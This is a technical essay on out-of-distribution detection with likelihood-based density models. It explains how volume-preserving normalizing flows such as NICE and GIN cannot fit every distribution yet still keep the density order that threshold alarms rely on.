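# Out-of-distribution detection with density models that cannot fit the data

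## Density scores, alarm thresholds and normalizing flows

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. A neural network returns an output for almost any input of the right shape, however little it resembles the training examples, so engineers often run a separate monitor alongside it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector developed for the European market that encounters a Chinese sign. The safety argument for a car with this detector holds only under the conditions its developers specified, and the monitor is meant to detect when the car has left them.

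Christopher Bishop proposed an early monitor of this kind in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Companies found it hard to demonstrate that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and he saw novel inputs as an important potential source of error. He proposed fitting a probability density to the training inputs and distrusting the network wherever that density is low, and he tried this on a system that monitors oil flow in multiphase pipelines. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits him with the first use of generative models for this purpose. In *Neural Networks* (1996), Jordan and Bishop described a medical version that fits a density model to mammograms without cancer, then marks image regions to which the model assigns a low probability density for an experienced clinician to examine.

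### From density to alarm

A probability density is probability per unit of volume, so it can exceed one. Only its integral over a region is a probability. The likelihood score of an input $x$ is $\log p_\theta(x)$, the log of the density that a fitted model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to $x$.

To turn the score into an alarm, an operator picks a tolerable false alarm rate, say 1% of normal inputs. She scores 1,000 normal inputs that were not used in training (the calibration set), sorts the scores and puts the threshold just above the tenth lowest. Inputs that score above the threshold make up the accepted region, and all others raise an alarm. The procedure needs no OOD examples, which is much of its appeal, since nobody can collect a sample of everything unforeseen. The alarm depends only on the density order, the ranking of inputs from most to least dense, so squaring every density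 would move the threshold without changing any decision.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, which does not depend on a single threshold. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random normal input scores higher than a random OOD input. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to score higher. Each AUROC applies to one OOD test set, and it averages over all false alarm rates, including those too high for any operator to accept.

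Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, reconstruct Bishop's reasoning for treating low density as a sign that an input is OOD. They frame the problem as a choice between two hypotheses: the input came from the density of normal inputs, $p_{\text{in}}$, or from some other density, $p_{\text{out}}$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test that misses the fewest OOD inputs at a given false alarm rate is a threshold on the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Since $p_{\text{out}}$ is not known in advance, Bishop took it to be constant over a large area, which makes the ratio large exactly where $p_{\text{in}}$ is small.

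A density threshold is the best possible test against evenly scattered inputs, but it isn't guaranteed to be the best against any other source. Zhang and Wischik distinguish outliers from OOD inputs. An outlier is a point of low density, so the score finds outliers by construction. An OOD input is a point from another source, which may produce points of high density. For example, if normal data follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the other source is a much narrower Gaussian with the same centre, even a perfect model of the normal data gives the OOD points higher densities on average. Nalisnick and colleagues reported failures of likelihood scores on image data in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), but researchers dispute how much imperfect models contribute to these failures.

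### Fitting the density

Most density models train by maximum likelihood: an optimizer adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average log density of the training data. The same procedure minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true density $p$ to the model,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\log p(x)-\log p_\theta(x)\big],$$

because the first term inside the brackets does not depend on $\theta$. The divergence is the average excess log loss of the model over the true distribution, and it reaches zero only when the two agree.

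The training loss is an average over places where data fall, so training constrains the density in empty regions only through the requirement that the whole density integrate to one. This is a problem for an alarm, because OOD inputs often land in empty regions. The loss also does not show how far a finished model is from the true density, because that distance depends on $\mathbb{E}[\log p(x)]$, the negative entropy of the data, which is unknown for any real data set.

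For images, papers usually report the loss in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p_\theta(x)/D$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values and each value is on its original scale of 256 levels. Lower is better. Dividing by $D$ makes large differences look small. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension is 307 bits in total, or a factor of about $2^{307}$ in density.

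### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a density model built from an invertible function $f$. The function maps each input $x$ to a latent code $z=f(x)$ with the same number of coordinates, and training shapes $f$ so that the codes of normal data look like draws from a simple base distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. To generate new data, one draws a code from the base and applies the inverse of $f$. The density follows from the change-of-variables formula:

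$$\log p_\theta(x)=\log p_Z\big(f(x)\big)+\log\left|\det J_f(x)\right|.$$

Here $p_Z$ is the base density, and the Jacobian $J_f(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$ at $x$. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f$ scales a tiny volume around $x$.

Suppose a one-dimensional flow $f$ maps two inputs to $z=-1$ and $z=+1$, where the standard Gaussian has the same density, 0.242. Around the first input, $f$ stretches the axis threefold, so an interval of width 0.1 becomes one of width 0.3 and receives probability of about $0.242\times0.3=0.0726$. Dividing by the original width of 0.1 gives a density of 0.726. Around the second input, $f$ shrinks the axis by half, so the density is only 0.121. The sixfold difference in density between the inputs comes entirely from the local stretching.

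The determinant term also penalizes a flow for squeezing the data together. Without it, the flow could raise the base term by mapping all the data to the peak of the Gaussian, as *NICE* (Dinh, Krueger and Bengio, 2014) points out.

Computing the determinant of a general matrix with thousands of rows is expensive, and a general neural network has no convenient inverse. Coupling layers avoid both problems. A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, $a$ and $b$, leaves $b$ alone and changes $a$ by a simple rule whose settings depend on $b$. In the affine coupling that Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, introduced, the rule is

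$$a' = a\odot e^{s(b)}+t(b),\qquad b'=b,$$

where $s$ and $t$ are neural networks and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. To invert the layer, one reads $b$ off the output, recomputes $s(b)$ and $t(b)$, subtracts the translation and divides by the scale. Neither network ever needs an inverse, so both can be as complicated as the designer likes. The Jacobian is triangular, and its log determinant is just the sum of the components of $s(b)$. A single layer leaves half the coordinates untouched, so a practical flow stacks many layers, varies the split between them and adds up their log determinants.

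RealNVP works this way, and so does Glow, a larger image model that Kingma and Dhariwal published in 2018. Since $s$ depends on $b$, the volume change of these flows varies from input to input, as in the example above.

### Flows that preserve volume

A volume-preserving flow has the same Jacobian determinant at every input. Some authors reserve the name for a determinant of exactly one; Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, allow any constant, which is the more useful convention here because a fixed factor never changes which of two inputs is denser. With a standard Gaussian base the score reduces to

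$$\log p_\theta(x)=\text{const}-\tfrac12\|f(x)\|^2 .$$

The score depends only on the latent code's distance from the origin, and the accepted region is the set of inputs that $f$ maps into a ball. In the one-dimensional example, the two inputs would have to receive equal density.

Each coupling layer in NICE, the predecessor of RealNVP, drops the scale and computes $a'=a+t(b)$. This only shifts coordinates, so the layer's Jacobian determinant is one. Dinh and colleagues noted that at least three such layers are needed for every coordinate to influence every other, and they generally used four. They then added one learned scaling factor per coordinate, the same for all inputs, so the total volume change is constant but not necessarily one.

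On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs, Dinh and colleagues reported a log-likelihood for NICE that converts to about 4.48 bits per dimension, while RealNVP reached 3.49. Draxler and colleagues attribute NICE's worse result to volume preservation. This may explain part of the gap, but RealNVP also introduced convolutional networks, a multi-scale architecture and batch normalization, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of volume preservation.

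GIN, the General Incompressible-flow Network, constrains the scales again. *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)* (Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe, 2020) starts from the affine coupling and sets the last component of $s(b)$ to minus the sum of the others, so that the scales in each layer multiply to one. If a layer scales three coordinates, doubling one and tripling another, it must shrink the third to one sixth of its size. The scales can still vary with the input, which makes GIN more flexible than NICE, but the total volume change is the same for every input.

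Hamiltonian flows move positions $q$ and momenta $p$ according to Hamilton's equations from mechanics, $\dot q=\partial H/\partial p$ and $\dot p=-\partial H/\partial q$, where the energy function $H(q,p)$ is a neural network. The expansion from the first equation, $\partial^2H/\partial q\,\partial p$, cancels the expansion from the second, so the motion preserves volume for any such network. *Hamiltonian Generative Networks* (Toth, Jaegle and colleagues, 2019) uses an energy of the form $K(p)+V(q)$ and approximates the motion with leapfrog steps, which alternate between shifting $p$ by a function of $q$ and shifting $q$ by a function of $p$. Each shift is a NICE layer whose translation is a gradient.

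Ordinary data do not include momenta, so Toth and colleagues treat momenta as hidden variables. The density of the data alone is then an integral that nobody can compute exactly, so they train on a lower bound. A monitor built on such a model would have to threshold that bound or some other estimate of the density. Toth and colleagues also mistakenly list volume preservation among the requirements for any normalizing flow; RealNVP is a normalizing flow that does not preserve volume.

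One reason people accept the constraint has little to do with alarms. They want disentanglement, which means giving each meaningful factor of variation its own latent coordinate. In principal component analysis, the spread of the data along a component measures how much that component matters, because a rotation preserves volume. Sorrenson and colleagues wanted spread to measure importance in a nonlinear map too, so they fitted one Gaussian per class in the latent space of GIN and ranked the coordinates by spread. On 240,000 handwritten digits, they found 22 coordinates that encode features of shape such as slant and width, and treated the rest as noise.

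Physicists use volume preservation for a different purpose, to change the temperature of a modeled distribution. At thermal equilibrium, cooling a system from $T_{\text{high}}$ to $T_{\text{low}}$ raises its density to the power $T_{\text{high}}/T_{\text{low}}$, up to normalization. If the base is a Gaussian with variance $T$, a volume-preserving flow has log density $\text{const}-\|f(x)\|^2/2T$, so changing the base variance produces the required power. This would fail if the Jacobian determinant varied with $x$, because the volume factor would also have to be raised to that power, and changing the base variance leaves it unchanged. In *Temperature Steerable Flows and Boltzmann Generators* (2021), Dibak and colleagues use this property with RealNVP-style layers whose log scales have their mean subtracted, plus one trainable overall scale. *Scalable Inference-Time Annealing with Surrogate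 Likelihood Estimators* (2026) restates the same condition.

Where the data are positions and momenta, real dynamics preserve volume in that space, and so does a Hamiltonian flow. *Equivariant Hamiltonian Flows* (2019) notes that a Hamiltonian flow also requires less computation than general continuous-time flows, which must track the volume change along the path. *Fixed-kinetic Neural Hamiltonian Flows for enhanced interpretability and reduced complexity* (2023) adds that the integrator guarantees reversibility, so the designer can choose the type of network freely.

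### A family that is too small

Draxler and colleagues call a family of models universal if, for every target distribution, some sequence of models in the family converges to it. A restricted density model belongs to a family that is not universal. For some data distributions, the KL divergence between the data distribution and every model in the family is at least some fixed positive value. The learned bias is the systematic difference between the true density and the best density the family can reach.

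The simplest restricted model is a single Gaussian. Let half the data cluster around $-3$ and half around $+3$, each with standard deviation 1. Maximum likelihood picks the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 10, whose density is 0.126 at the midpoint and 0.080 at the cluster centres. The true densities are 0.004 and 0.199. The model therefore assigns a higher density to a nearly empty region than to the cluster centres, and more samples would only make its estimates of the mean and variance more precise. On one-dimensional data, a volume-preserving flow with a Gaussian base has the same problem, because a map with constant stretch is a straight line and so can only produce another Gaussian. In higher dimensions the map can bend, but such flows still cannot fit every distribution.

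Errors from too little data or poor training differ from errors that arise because the model cannot fit the data. Hodge and colleagues distinguish gaps caused by insufficient or faulty data, such as a rare traffic sign with few training images, from gaps caused by the model's structure or training. For density models, it is useful to separate structure from training, because longer or better training can fix a bad optimum but cannot expand the set of distributions the model can represent.

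A restricted model family, too few samples and poor optimization may produce similar symptoms. In tests on artificial data, Sorrenson and colleagues saw GIN split one genuine factor of variation across several latent coordinates when the clusters overlapped too little. More samples fixed this if the gap between clusters was not too wide. An initial learning rate that was too low caused the same split by leading to bad local optima. If the model family were too restricted, the error would remain even with more samples and a higher initial learning rate. That error is hard to isolate on real data, because the entropy of the data is unknown and a high loss may just reflect noise. Artificial distributions with a known density allow a direct check.

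## What a volume-preserving flow learns instead of the data distribution

Draxler and colleagues ran such a check in two dimensions. They used 15 GIN coupling blocks and one learned overall scale to fit an equal mixture of two round Gaussian clusters, one centred at $(-0.5,-0.5)$ with variance 0.2 per coordinate and one at $(0.5,0.5)$ with variance 0.1. The GIN flow gave both clusters the wrong density. A shortage of data cannot explain this, because they drew a fresh batch of 128 points at each of 25,000 training steps. A second flow, identical except that its volume change could vary, did not have this problem. The GIN flow's density also closely matched a prediction that they had computed on a grid without a neural network.

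### Sorting cells by density

To see where the prediction comes from, cut data space and latent space into small cubes of equal size, and take a flow whose Jacobian determinant is one. Such a flow can move cubes around but cannot enlarge or shrink them, so in this simplified picture it is a permutation $\pi$ that sends data cube $i$ to latent cube $\pi(i)$. If $P_i$ is the probability of data cube $i$ and $Q_j$ is the probability of latent cube $j$ under the Gaussian base, then

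$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\theta)\approx\text{const}-\sum_i P_i\log Q_{\pi(i)} .$$

As an example, suppose three data cubes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and three latent cubes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The permutation determines which data cube receives which latent probability, but it cannot change the latent probabilities themselves. Matching the cubes in order gives a KL divergence of 0.040 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Swapping the destinations of the first two data cubes raises it to 0.193 nats. No permutation brings it to zero, because the two lists of probabilities differ.

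The same reasoning works for any number of cubes. Suppose data cube $i$ is more probable than cube $j$ but goes to a less probable latent cube. Swapping their destinations lowers the loss by $(P_i-P_j)\log(Q_{\text{high}}/Q_{\text{low}})$, which is positive. The loss is therefore lowest when the densest data cube goes to the densest latent cube, the second densest to the second densest, and so on.

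A trained flow is smooth, so it cannot shuffle cubes exactly, but it can come close. Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026), in *Constructive conditional normalizing flows*, approximate volume-preserving maps by permutations of small cubes, then build each permutation from smaller volume-preserving flows that swap cubes. The training loss of a volume-preserving flow depends only on the flow's overall scale and the average squared length of the latent codes, so on bounded data, a smooth flow that closely approximates the best permutation has nearly the lowest loss. Such a flow may need a great many steps, since the number in their construction grows at best like $1/\varepsilon^d$ for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions. A real flow with a few dozen layers may fall short of the sorted optimum, in which case its error is larger than the learned bias.

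### From cells to concentric shells

As the cubes shrink, sorting sends the densest part of the data to the origin and wraps the rest around it in concentric shells of falling density. Let $V(v)$ be the volume of the region where the data density is at least $v$. The data with density $v$ land at the radius $R(v)$ of the ball that has this volume:

$$\kappa_D\,R(v)^D=V(v),$$

where $\kappa_D$ is the volume of the unit ball in $D$ dimensions. The result is a new density $p^*$ on latent space. It is round and decreases outward, and it has the same volume above every density level as $p$ does, so it also has the same entropy $H(p)$.

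The flow can still choose its overall scale. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of $p^*$ along each coordinate. Theorem 4.1 of Draxler and colleagues states that for any continuous, bounded data density and any volume-preserving flow with a standard Gaussian base,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\theta)\;\ge\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)\big)=\tfrac D2\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)-H(p).$$

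The right-hand side is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance as $p^*$ minus the entropy of $p^*$. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so the difference is never negative, and it is zero only when $p^*$ is Gaussian.

The best flow sorts the data and then multiplies every coordinate by $1/\sigma$. The paper introduces a constant $C$ as the Jacobian determinant and gives its optimal value as $1/\sigma$, but in the proof $C$ acts as the scale factor for each dimension. The determinant of the best flow is therefore $C^D=\sigma^{-D}$, which is the value to compare with the determinant of a trained flow.

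The bound depends on how much volume the data occupy at each density level, not on the shape of that volume. For example, the map $(x_1,x_2)\mapsto(x_1,\,x_2+x_1^2)$ bends a round Gaussian into a crescent without changing any area, so a volume-preserving flow can fit the crescent exactly, but it cannot fit a square of constant density.

In the plane the best model density has a simple form. Let $V(x)$ be the area on which the data are at least as dense as at $x$, and let $m$ be the average of $V(x)$ over the data. Then

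$$p_\theta(x)=\frac1m\,e^{-V(x)/m},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=1+\log m-H(p).$$

For the two clusters above, the true density is 0.80 at the centre of the tight cluster and 0.40 at the centre of the wide one. The formula gives roughly 0.6 and 0.45, so the best volume-preserving model's density is too low at the tight cluster's centre and too high at the wide one's. The tight cluster is still denser, and in general the sorted optimum keeps the density order that a threshold alarm relies on.

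### A uniform region, worked in full

Let the data be uniform on a region of area 1 in the plane. The true density is 1 inside and 0 outside, and $H(p)=0$. Theorem 4.1 assumes a continuous density, but replacing the sharp edge with a narrow enough ramp changes the numbers below arbitrarily little. All points in the region have the same density, so sorting by density does not order them, and any area-preserving map of the region onto a disc is equally good. If the region is already a disc, the flow only has to rescale it.

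If we break the tie from the centre outward, $V(x)$ is the area of the part of the disc closer to the centre than $x$. Over the data, $V(x)$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so $m=\tfrac12$ and the best model density is $2e^{-2V(x)}$, which falls from 2.0 at the centre to $2e^{-2}\approx0.27$ at the edge. This density is too high on the inner 35% of the area and too low on the remaining 65%. Because the Gaussian extends past the edge, the model also puts $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, of its probability outside the disc, where there are no data. The KL divergence is $1-\log2\approx0.307$ nats.

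The disc has radius 0.564, and the variance of $p^*$ per coordinate is $1/(4\pi)$. The best scale per dimension is therefore $\sqrt{4\pi}\approx3.54$, and the determinant is its square, $4\pi\approx12.6$.

Changing the scale does not help. If the flow's density at the centre is $h$, its determinant is $2\pi h$, the share of its probability outside the region is $e^{-h}$, and the KL divergence is $h/2-\log h$.

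| Determinant | Density at centre | Density at edge | Model probability outside | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 37% | 0.50 |
| 12.6 | 2.0 | 0.27 | 13.5% | 0.307 |
| 25.1 | 4.0 | 0.07 | 1.8% | 0.61 |

Maximum likelihood gives an intermediate determinant. With a smaller one, the model's density is correct at the centre but more than a third of its probability lies outside the region, while with a larger one, nearly all the probability lies inside but too little of it is in the outer part.

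### The proof that the family is not universal

Draxler and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that flows with a constant Jacobian determinant are not universal under KL divergence. Their counterexample is a density close to uniform on a square. It is 0.9 on a square of side 1 and falls linearly to zero over a surrounding margin about 0.054 wide, which holds the remaining 10% of the probability.

The proof works by finding an event whose probability differs between the data distribution and the model. By Pinsker's inequality, if the two probabilities differ by $\delta$, the KL divergence is at least $2\delta^2$. Let $A$ be the set of points where the model density exceeds 0.8. There are two cases.

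If $A$ is empty, the model density is at most 0.8 everywhere on the square, so the model gives the square a probability of at most 0.8. The square's probability under the data distribution is 0.9, so $\delta\ge0.1$ and the divergence is at least 0.02 nats.

If $A$ is not empty, the flow maps it onto a disc around the latent origin. For a determinant $J$, the area of $A$ in data space is

$$|A|=\frac{2\pi}{J}\log\frac{J}{1.6\,\pi}.$$

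A small $J$ makes the model's peak too low to exceed 0.8 over much area, and a large $J$ makes it too narrow. The area where the model density exceeds 0.8 is largest when the peak is $0.8e$, and it is then $1/(0.8e)\approx0.46$. On at least 54% of the square, therefore, the model density is at most 0.8 while the data density is 0.9. The probabilities that the data and the model assign to that part differ by at least $0.54\times0.1=0.054$, so the divergence is at least about 0.0058 nats.

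This number is small because the proof only requires it to be positive. The formula from Theorem 4.1 gives about 0.26 nats for the same target, more than forty times as much. The proof also shows more than the theorem states, because it bounds the difference in probability first and so rules out convergence in total variation (the largest difference in probability over all events) as well as in KL divergence.

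The theorem has changed practice in one field that uses these flows. Wahl, Rousselot and colleagues (2024), whose group overlaps with that of Draxler and colleagues, cite it in *TRADE* as an argument against temperature-steerable flows. They describe the constant determinant of those flows as a severe limit on expressivity. They instead leave the architecture unrestricted and train the flow to satisfy an equation for how the density must change with temperature.

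### High dimensions and a chi-square check

The uniform example extends to a ball in $D$ dimensions. If the ball has radius $R$, the variance per coordinate is $R^2/(D+2)$, and Theorem 4.1 gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac D2\log\frac{2e}{D+2}+\log\Gamma\!\left(\frac D2+1\right)\approx\tfrac12\log(\pi D)-1,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, and the approximation holds for large $D$.

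| Dimensions | KL (nats) | KL in bits per dimension | Model probability outside the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 13.5% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 29% |
| 100 | 1.89 | 0.027 | 43% |
| 3,072 | 3.59 | 0.0017 | 49% |

The last row has the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image. A loss of 0.0017 bits per dimension does not show up in scores that papers report to two decimals, yet almost half of the model's samples fall outside the region that holds all of the data. Most of these samples are beyond the edge by only a percent or two of the radius, so whether they matter depends on what the model is used for.

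The bias can be much larger when some of the data are far denser than the rest. If the two clusters from the experiment, with variances 0.2 and 0.1, are far apart in 3,072 dimensions, the tighter one occupies a negligible share of the total volume, so $p^*$ is close to an even mixture of two concentric Gaussians with these variances. The best single Gaussian has variance 0.15, and the KL divergence is about 90 nats, which is still only 0.04 bits per dimension. The bias here grows in proportion to $D$, whereas for the ball it grows only with the logarithm of $D$.

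There is a more sensitive test than the loss, and it needs no knowledge of the true density. If a volume-preserving flow fits the data exactly, the latent codes follow a standard Gaussian. Their squared length $\|f(x)\|^2$ is then a sum of $D$ independent squared Gaussian variables, which by definition follows a chi-square distribution with $D$ degrees of freedom. The log density of a random normal input is therefore

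$$\log p_\theta(x)=\text{const}-\tfrac12\chi^2_D .$$

A chi-square variable with $D$ degrees of freedom has variance $2D$, so the log density must have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{D/2}$, which is 39 nats for $D=3072$. An operator can compare this value with the standard deviation of the log densities on the calibration set. With 1,000 inputs, the sampling error of the measured standard deviation is only about 2%.

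She can learn much less from the mean of $\|f(x)\|^2$ than from its spread. A flow with a learned overall scale maximizes its likelihood by setting this mean to $D$ on the training data, however wrong the rest of the density is. In the ball example, the log densities have a standard deviation of about 1 nat, while a correct model's would have 39. In the two-cluster example, the inputs split into two groups whose log densities lie about 512 nats, or 13 expected standard deviations, above and below the mean. The check easily exposes both errors, which would be hard to notice in the loss per dimension.

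The same condition determines which data a volume-preserving flow could fit in principle. If the map need not be continuous, the flow can fit the data exactly if and only if the true log density of a random data point is distributed as a constant minus half a chi-square variable with $D$ degrees of freedom. This follows from Theorem 4.1, because the distribution of the log density determines the volume at each level, which in turn determines $p^*$.

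If the check fails, the cause could be the learned bias, poor training or too few samples. The check can also pass when the fit is poor, for example if all the codes have the right lengths but lie on one side of the origin. Continuous flows also cannot have more modes than their base distribution, and the check may not detect this limitation.

### Flows that can change volume

In the plane, a GIN layer changes one coordinate at a time, so the constraint on its scales allows only a shift, as in NICE. After the best rescaling, the uniform disc has radius 2 and unit variance in each coordinate. Its horizontal slice at height $b$ is centred on zero and has variance $(4-b^2)/3$, which is 1.33 at $b=0$ and 0.25 at $b=1.8$. The slices need different amounts of stretching, but the layer can only shift them sideways, which doesn't help because they are already centred.

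An affine coupling can stretch each slice by its own factor. Draxler and colleagues use the best possible layer of this kind, which replaces the active coordinates $a$ by

$$\tilde a_i=\frac{a_i-m_i(b)}{\sigma_i(b)},$$

where $m_i(b)$ and $\sigma_i(b)$ are the mean and standard deviation of $a_i$ among points with the same passive coordinates $b$. After a suitable rotation of the data, such a layer lowers the KL divergence by

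$$\Delta=\tfrac12\sum_i\mathbb E_b\big[m_i(b)^2+\sigma_i(b)^2-1-\log\sigma_i(b)^2\big].$$

For the disc, this is 0.049 nats, so one ideal layer removes about a sixth of the 0.307 nats that no volume-preserving flow can remove.

The universality proof starts from the data distribution and repeatedly adds the rotation and affine coupling that lower the loss most. No layer raises the loss, and the total reduction cannot exceed the initial loss, so the improvements must shrink to zero. The possible improvement is zero only for a standard Gaussian. If no conditional mean needs correcting under any rotation, the distribution must be rotationally symmetric, and a rotationally symmetric distribution whose conditional variances are all one must be Gaussian. The argument needs only finite networks with a bounded stretch per layer.

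Affine couplings are thus universal under the paper's own measure of convergence, which is how much improvement one more layer could bring. This is weaker than convergence in KL divergence, because the improvements could in principle fade while some loss remains. Draxler and colleagues only conjecture that this does not happen. In a test on 20 Gaussians arranged in a ring, the divergence kept falling as they added 100 layers. Their proof also does not show how many layers are needed for a given accuracy.

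Later work has strengthened the case for flows with a variable volume change. *STARFlow* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an image model with 3.8 billion parameters built from affine autoregressive flows, in which the shift and scale of each coordinate depend on the coordinates before it. The paper sketches a proof that three such blocks with alternating orderings can approximate any continuous density. With two blocks, the distribution of each coordinate given the earlier ones is an infinite mixture of Gaussians, which is flexible enough, except for the last coordinate, which remains a single Gaussian until a third block is added.

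Neural ODEs move points along a learned velocity field. *Constructive approximate transport maps with normalizing flows* (2024) shows explicitly how to construct one that makes the KL divergence as small as desired. This kind of convergence is still a conjecture for affine couplings.

*Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows* (Schönlieb and Iske, 2026) provides good evidence that the trouble with volume-preserving flows is not that they cannot stretch space enough. The paper studies maps that stretch or shrink distances by at most a fixed factor, which also keeps the volume change between fixed limits. For every target density, such maps can bring the average absolute difference in density below any tolerance, as long as the limits may widen when the tolerance shrinks. For mixtures of Gaussians with a common covariance, the paper also proves convergence in KL divergence. Volume-preserving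 flows fail even the weaker criterion, the average absolute difference, because the proof of Theorem 4.2 bounds total variation. Flows can therefore be universal if their volume change is limited, but not if it is constant. None of these papers disputes Theorem 4.1 or 4.2.

### Why an earlier universality proof does not contradict this

*Representational aspects of depth and conditioning in normalizing flows* (Koehler, Mehta and Risteski, 2020) proves that three affine couplings can bring a Gaussian arbitrarily close to any distribution with a density and bounded support in an even number of dimensions. Draxler and colleagues noticed that the flow in this proof preserves volume. This is compatible with volume-preserving flows failing to learn the data distribution, because the proof uses Wasserstein distance to measure closeness, which is roughly how far probability has to travel to turn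 one distribution into the other.

The construction stores information in decimal places. In the plane, let the Gaussian sample be $(X_1,X_2)=(0.73,\,1.4)$. The first layer multiplies $X_2$ by 0.01 and adds $X_1$ rounded to one decimal, which gives 0.714. The first decimal now gives the approximate value of $X_1$, and the remaining decimals encode $X_2$. The second layer uses both values to compute where the sample should go. It stores the result in the first coordinate, with later decimals encoding the information needed to set the second coordinate. The third layer uses those decimals to set the second coordinate. The second and third layers each also shrink the old value of the coordinate they change to almost zero. Every scale in the three layers is a constant, so the volume change is the same everywhere.

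If the second and third layers shrink by a factor of 0.001 each, the whole flow shrinks areas by a factor of $10^8$. Its output is a set of tiny, extremely dense specks, spread over the target region so that every neighbourhood has about the right share of probability. Hardly any probability would have to move far to match the target, so the Wasserstein distance is small. But nearly every point of the region lies between specks, where the model density is close to zero. For the uniform target on a region of area 1, the lowest KL divergence that any volume-preserving flow with peak density $h$ can reach is $h/2-\log h$, which is about 8 million nats with this shrinkage. As the construction becomes more accurate in Wasserstein distance, its KL divergence grows without limit.

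Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet give a simpler example of a map that barely moves any point but causes a large error in density. On a circle of length 1, the map $x\mapsto x+\alpha h\sin(2\pi x/h)$ moves each point by at most $\alpha h$, which is 0.001 when $\alpha=0.1$ and $h=0.01$. Applied to uniform data, the map produces a density that oscillates between 0.61 and 2.7, and this range stays the same however small $h$ becomes. The error comes entirely from the Jacobian determinant, which a measure of displacement does not include.

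Koehler and colleagues acknowledge the gap, remarking that universality in KL divergence is a stronger property and probably much harder to prove. They add that it matters because maximum likelihood minimizes KL divergence. The models that minimize the two measures can be extremely different. Many of the universality results that *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) lists for other flows also concern convergence in distribution, which alone does not guarantee accurate densities at individual points.

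They also show that padding each input with as many zeros as it has coordinates makes NICE universal in Wasserstein distance. Three shifts are enough. The first writes the desired output into the padded half, the second uses it to overwrite the original half, and the third clears the copy. The padded data lie in a subspace that has no volume in the larger space, so preserving volume there no longer constrains the flow. But the padded data also have no density in that space, and the flow usually loses its tractable change-of-variables formula, so a monitor has no likelihood score to use. In their experiments, zero padding also trained worst, and Gaussian noise padding trained best.

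## Wrong density values versus wrong density order

In the two-cluster example, the best volume-preserving flow assigns the wrong density to both cluster centres but still ranks them correctly. If an operator sets the alarm threshold from calibration scores, wrong density values don't harm detection as long as their order is right.

Clémençon and Thomas (2017), in *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, make the distinction precise. They measure the volume of the region an alarm accepts when it is set to accept a given share of normal data. A smaller region is better because it leaves less room for OOD inputs. They prove that the true density and strictly increasing functions of it are the only scores that give the smallest possible volume at every share.

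They also show that a more accurate density estimate can be worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Their normal data follow a bell curve on the interval from 0 to 1, with standard deviation 0.15. One estimate shifts the true density sideways by 0.05, and another adds a constant of about 2.3 to it. The second has a much larger root-mean-square error, but it ranks inputs perfectly because it preserves the order of the true density values, while the shifted estimate accepts some off-centre regions. The second estimate does not integrate to one, but dividing it by its integral makes it a proper density with the same order, and its error is then still about twice that of the shifted estimate (0.66 against 0.32).

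### Why the ideal flow keeps the order

Draxler and colleagues do not discuss alarms, but it follows from their Theorem 4.1 that an ideal volume-preserving flow keeps the density order. The best flow sorts the data by density, so the latent radius of an input depends only on $V(x)$, the volume on which the data are at least as dense as at $x$. If $p(x)>p(y)$, then $V(x)<V(y)$, because a continuous density takes every value between $p(y)$ and $p(x)$ somewhere, and the points where it does so fill some volume. The code of $x$ therefore lies closer to the origin, where the Gaussian base is denser. This means that

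$$p_\theta(x)=T\big(p(x)\big)$$

for some strictly increasing function $T$. The AUROC depends only on which of two inputs scores higher, and $T$ never changes that. The ideal flow therefore has the same AUROC as the true density against every OOD source. A threshold at the same quantile of normal scores also accepts the same region.

Even a perfect density model can have a poor AUROC. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, take a standard Gaussian in the plane as the normal data and move each sample to the diagonal line without changing its distance from the origin. The resulting OOD samples all lie on a line, but their log densities under the Gaussian have exactly the same distribution as those of normal inputs, so a perfect model's AUROC is 0.5.

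The function $T$ is not defined where the true density is constant, as in the uniform example, because the flow maps inputs with the same true density to a range of radii.

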